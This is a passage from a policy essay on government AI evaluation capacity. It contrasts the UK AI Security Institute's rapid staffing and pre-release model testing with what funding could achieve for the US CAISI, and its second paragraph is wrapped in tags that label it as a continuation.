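UK AISI shows how quickly a government can build this skill outside an intelligence agency, although it does not directly disprove the claim, which is only about federal agencies. In June 2023, the department that created the institute had one AI researcher. By the following spring, the team had tested a frontier model before its release. By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical researchers, and it said its AI agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants. Two years later, it was building Zero Energy.

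The United States could probably do something similar with CAISI if it funded the center well enough. A year of funding at the British level would cost less than 1 percent of the $9 billion chip request. CAISI would still need the NSA's cleared staff and networks for most classified tests. More money also would not help much if the center kept losing its directors.
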